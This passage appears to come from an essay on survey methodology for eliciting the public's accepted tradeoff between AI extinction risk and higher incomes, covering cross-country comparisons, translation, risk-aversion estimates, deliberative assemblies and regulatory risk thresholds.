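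Coleman and colleagues found that about 7% of Americans and 9% of Chinese respondents thought extinction within the next 100 years would be good, and more than a fifth in each country thought it would be neither good nor bad. Someone with either opinion might accept a large risk for a small benefit, and an analyst could mistake this for a strong desire to be rich. Researchers should therefore ask respondents how bad extinction would be before offering them any gambles.

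### Asking the same question in several countries

Coleman and colleagues are also among the few researchers who have asked people in both China and the United States about extinction. The median Chinese respondent put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 15%, and the median American put it at 5%. Neither this difference nor the one between 40% and 30% on the priority question was statistically significant. These results don't support the idea that Chinese people are optimistic about AI because they think extinction is unlikely. But the final samples had only 143 people in China and 185 in the United States, and the questions were not specifically about AI.

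The study shows how hard such comparisons are. A professional translated the survey into Mandarin, and a native speaker checked that it was clear and suited the culture. Yet the question about the likelihood of extinction covered the next 100 years in the American version and this century in the Chinese one. In China, 29% of respondents failed the attention check, compared with 7% in the United States. For a question as complicated as the sample gamble, researchers should also ask a few people in each country to explain it in their own words, because people can read a correct translation and still think of robots, or of a disaster that some people survive.

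The benefit has to account for local incomes. An extra $10,000 a year would raise an average American's consumption by a quarter but triple it for someone living on $5,000. If the poorer person accepted more risk, we could not tell whether the reason was poverty or the larger proportional gain. The sample question avoids this by multiplying everyone's income by ten. A second version could offer everyone the same final standard of living, which would show how much more risk people accept when they have more to gain.

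Identical answers can imply different values of γ. A 1% cutoff implies a γ of 4.5 for an average American. In a country where incomes would grow by 5% a year without AI instead of 2%, and nothing else differed, the same answer would imply 3.3. If growth stayed at 2% but a year of life were worth 2.5 years of consumption instead of 6, it would imply 6.6. With both differences, γ would be 4.6, close to the American figure only because the differences offset each other. Researchers therefore need a local v and a local growth forecast before they compare risk aversion between countries.

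Response style can still affect the results, because people who tend to say yes may accept more gambles. Researchers should give some respondents a gamble that no sensible person would take, such as a 5% chance of extinction with no benefit. If 20% accept it in one country and 5% in another, researchers can estimate how much of the difference in their other answers comes from agreeableness or carelessness. They can also ask half the sample whether the world should switch the system on and the other half whether it should leave the system off.

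Finally, the sample has to include the very poor people whom online panels miss. Carroll and colleagues ran their experiment in four countries, none of them poor. In India or Kenya, interviewers would have to visit villages with printed pictures of the risks and read the questions aloud to people who can't read. This costs far more than an online poll, so a careful survey of five or six countries might be better than a poor one of thirty.

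### Do people have a cutoff at all?

All of these methods assume that people already have preferences about this tradeoff. Hardly anyone has considered what chance of extinction they would accept for a higher income, so respondents may invent an answer on the spot, and that answer might depend on which question they were asked.

Some evidence supports this objection. Asking people the question about the city halved the risk at which they said extinction should become the top priority. But when the same people then chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on issues such as healthcare and education, they gave extinction no more priority than the other group did. If the percentages had reflected a firm view, people who gave lower ones should have been more willing to spend on preventing extinction.

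Estimates of the risk can also change within about an hour. At the Harvard event, attendees heard a speaker who argues that advanced AI would kill everyone, then a moderator's counterarguments, and asked questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median risk estimate rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

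But 75% of people who had already heard or read a great deal about the subject gave the same answer before and after the event, compared with 40% of those who had known only a little. This suggests that opinions become more stable as people learn more, although the questions were about perceived risk and the audience had chosen to come.

Deliberative methods are meant to give people that experience before they answer. In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite a randomly selected group to spend several days on one question. Participants read balanced material, question experts who disagree and discuss the arguments. For the AI tradeoff, they could answer the gambles at the start, at the end and again some months later. If their cutoffs stabilised, those answers would deserve more weight than a quick survey response. If the cutoffs kept changing, the objection would be much stronger.

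The assembly would have to be more balanced than the Harvard event, which had one main speaker. Its results would show what people might accept if they had time to think, but they would not describe the wider public, most of whom would never go through the same process.

Regulators already set numerical limits on risks that most people have never tried to quantify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from each plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

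Few passengers could have come up with the one-in-a-billion figure themselves, but people can comment on a limit that someone else proposes. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators can include the public when they set thresholds, and cite the American nuclear regulator's 1983 consultation. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI, and think society needs to discuss how much risk it is willing to accept. They also warn that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a threshold alone to determine whether a company may go ahead.

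A survey could copy the British rule's two limits by asking for the highest risk a person would definitely accept and the lowest they would definitely refuse, leaving the range between undecided. Someone who would accept a risk of 1 in 100,000, would refuse 1 in 100 and is unsure about everything between has no exact cutoff. But if she was considering only higher incomes and minds extinction no more than Jones assumes, her refusal at 1 in 100 still implies a γ of at least 4.5.
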